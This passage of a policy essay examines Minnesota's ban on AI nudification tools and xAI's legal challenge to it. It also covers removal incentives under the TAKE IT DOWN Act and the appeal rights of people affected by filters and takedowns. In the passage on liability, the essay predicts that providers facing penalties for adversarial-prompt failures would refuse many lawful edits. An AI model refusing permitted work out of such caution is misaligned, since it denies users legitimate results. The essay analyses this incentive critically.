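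Under the US First Amendment's overbreadth doctrine, a court can strike down a whole law if it has a substantial number of unconstitutional applications relative to its legitimate ones. *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, sets out xAI's arguments and the state's answers to them.

xAI argues that the law covers pictures that contain no nudity in the ordinary sense and has no exception for political, artistic, educational or medical value. The law borrows its definition of intimate parts from Minnesota's sexual-assault statute, which includes the inner thigh and the breast of any human being. A satirical picture of a male politician as a shirtless strongman could therefore count. The state replies that the realism test exempts parody. But it also says that the strongman picture is acceptable "so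 long as it is generated without the use of automatic tools", which suggests that making it with Grok could break the law. Viewers can recognise a scene as a joke and still believe that the chest belongs to the politician.

The state's broader reply is that the law regulates a tool rather than a message. A person can still make the same picture in Photoshop, because the law exempts work that involves substantial human skill. This leaves skilled artists free to express the idea but prevents other people from doing so with the easiest tool. For consensual images, the state says that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take a photograph. That is reasonable for many people, but a photograph can't show someone how her body might look after surgery, for example.

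xAI also objects that a provider can be liable even if it prohibits nudification and enforces the rule. The lowest failure rate that OpenAI has published for adversarial sexual prompts is 0.52%. If each failure counted as a violation, the expected penalty would be $2,600 for every such prompt a user tried. A provider facing that risk would probably refuse many lawful edits too. The EU ban is more forgiving because it asks whether the provider's safeguards were adequate.

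The state's strongest argument is that removal laws would not be enough. xAI says that the TAKE IT DOWN Act and Minnesota's existing deepfake law restrict less speech. The state replies that these laws are "downstream fixes", since the injury occurs when the generator makes the image, and removal requires someone to find the picture and a platform willing to act. xAI's own figures on suspended accounts support the point that existing laws had not stopped people from trying to make such images. The state's count of more than 440,000 reports of AI-made CSAM through June 2025 is weaker evidence, because it must include most of Amazon's reports, which Amazon says did not involve AI-made images.

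On 4 September, the district court refused to suspend the law. The judge found that xAI had waited too long and had not shown irreparable harm, and that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State" (quoted in Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). The judge did not decide whether xAI was likely to win on free speech. On 2 October, a federal appeals court blocked Minnesota from enforcing the law during the lawsuit, but that order doesn't settle whether the law is constitutional.

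### False notices and the 48-hour deadline

Civil-liberties groups make a similar argument about removal. Before the TAKE IT DOWN Act passed, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, warned that platforms often couldn't verify a claim in 48 hours and would remove lawful material to avoid penalties. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative campaigns for victims of intimate-image abuse and so had strong reason to want faster removal. It supported criminal penalties but also opposed the removal provision because it considered the safeguards against misuse inadequate.

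The Take It Down Act gives platforms a financial incentive to remove lawful images along with abusive ones. A platform can face a penalty of up to $53,088 for ignoring a valid request, but the Act protects it from liability for removing lawful material in good faith. Suppose an ignored valid request has a 1% chance of leading to the full penalty, and wrongly removing a lawful post costs the platform $5 in lost business and complaints. The expected penalty for ignoring a valid request is then about $531, so a platform that considered only its own costs would remove any reported image with more than about a 1% chance of being abusive. The Act also creates no specific penalty for lying in the good-faith statement that a request must include, whereas US copyright law lets people sue someone who knowingly sends a false notice.

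Copyright is another example of how a notice system can go wrong. In a sample of mostly automated copyright notices, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield found in 2016 that 4.2% of requests targeted material that clearly didn't match the work in question. Another 28.4% raised other doubts about their validity. Intimate-image requests may be more accurate, because victims usually write them individually. But a harasser, a competitor or an embarrassed public figure can also use them to hide something quickly. The invented women's copyright notices succeeded in the 2024 experiment on X, which suggests that some platforms do little checking.

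No platform or regulator appears to have published a count of false or abusive requests since enforcement of the Act began in May 2026. The FTC's complaint site is for failures to remove images, so its data will not show how often platforms remove the wrong ones. Platforms could measure this by having independent reviewers examine a random sample of removals, and by counting objections and restored posts. Reviewers without consent records could identify obvious errors, such as the removal of a news photograph of a clothed politician, more easily than false claims about genuine nudes.

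### Who bears the cost, and who can appeal

| Measure | People it monitors | Share who are innocent | Who may see the data | Ways to appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator filter | Everyone who uses the generator | Very high; about 97% of image conversations in the early 2026 Grok sample | Software, and staff who review flagged requests | Often none for one refusal; the company's form after a ban |
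| CSAM scanning and reports | Everyone who uploads a file | Very high among those scanned, unknown among those reported | Staff, NCMEC and police | The company's form; police can clear the user but can't restore the account |
| Face or identity check | Users and people in their pictures | Probably high | The operator or its identity contractor | Depends on the operator |
| Removal after a report | People whose posts somebody reports | Unknown | The platform's reviewers | A legal right in the EU; none under the TAKE IT DOWN Act |
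| Upload matching | Everyone who uploads to a participating platform | Very high | Software, and staff who check matches | The platform's procedure, without access to the hash list |
| Scanning on the phone | Everyone who sends pictures through the service | Very high | Software, and possibly staff after a match | Depends on the design |

Being wrongly accused harms a person more than being monitored, so the number of innocent people in the third column isn't enough to determine which measure does more harm. An automated check that stores no data may barely affect a lawful user, while a single mistaken report to police can affect someone for years.

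EU law offers the best-developed remedies to people whose posts are removed. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform must explain its decision and offer a free internal appeal that isn't decided by software alone, though small companies don't have to offer the appeal. The user can then take the dispute to an independent body. Platforms must also suspend people who frequently send clearly unfounded notices. These rights concern material that users post, so they generally don't help someone when a private generator refuses their prompt.

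After an ordinary refusal, the user can reword the request or try another service, so a full appeal may not be worth the effort. Users who are suspended or reported to the police need stronger protection. A company could let them keep their email and phone service during an appeal and submit medical records or written consent from the person pictured. It could also reconsider its decision if police find no crime. Mark had an innocent explanation and a police report clearing him, but Google had no procedure that required it to accept either.
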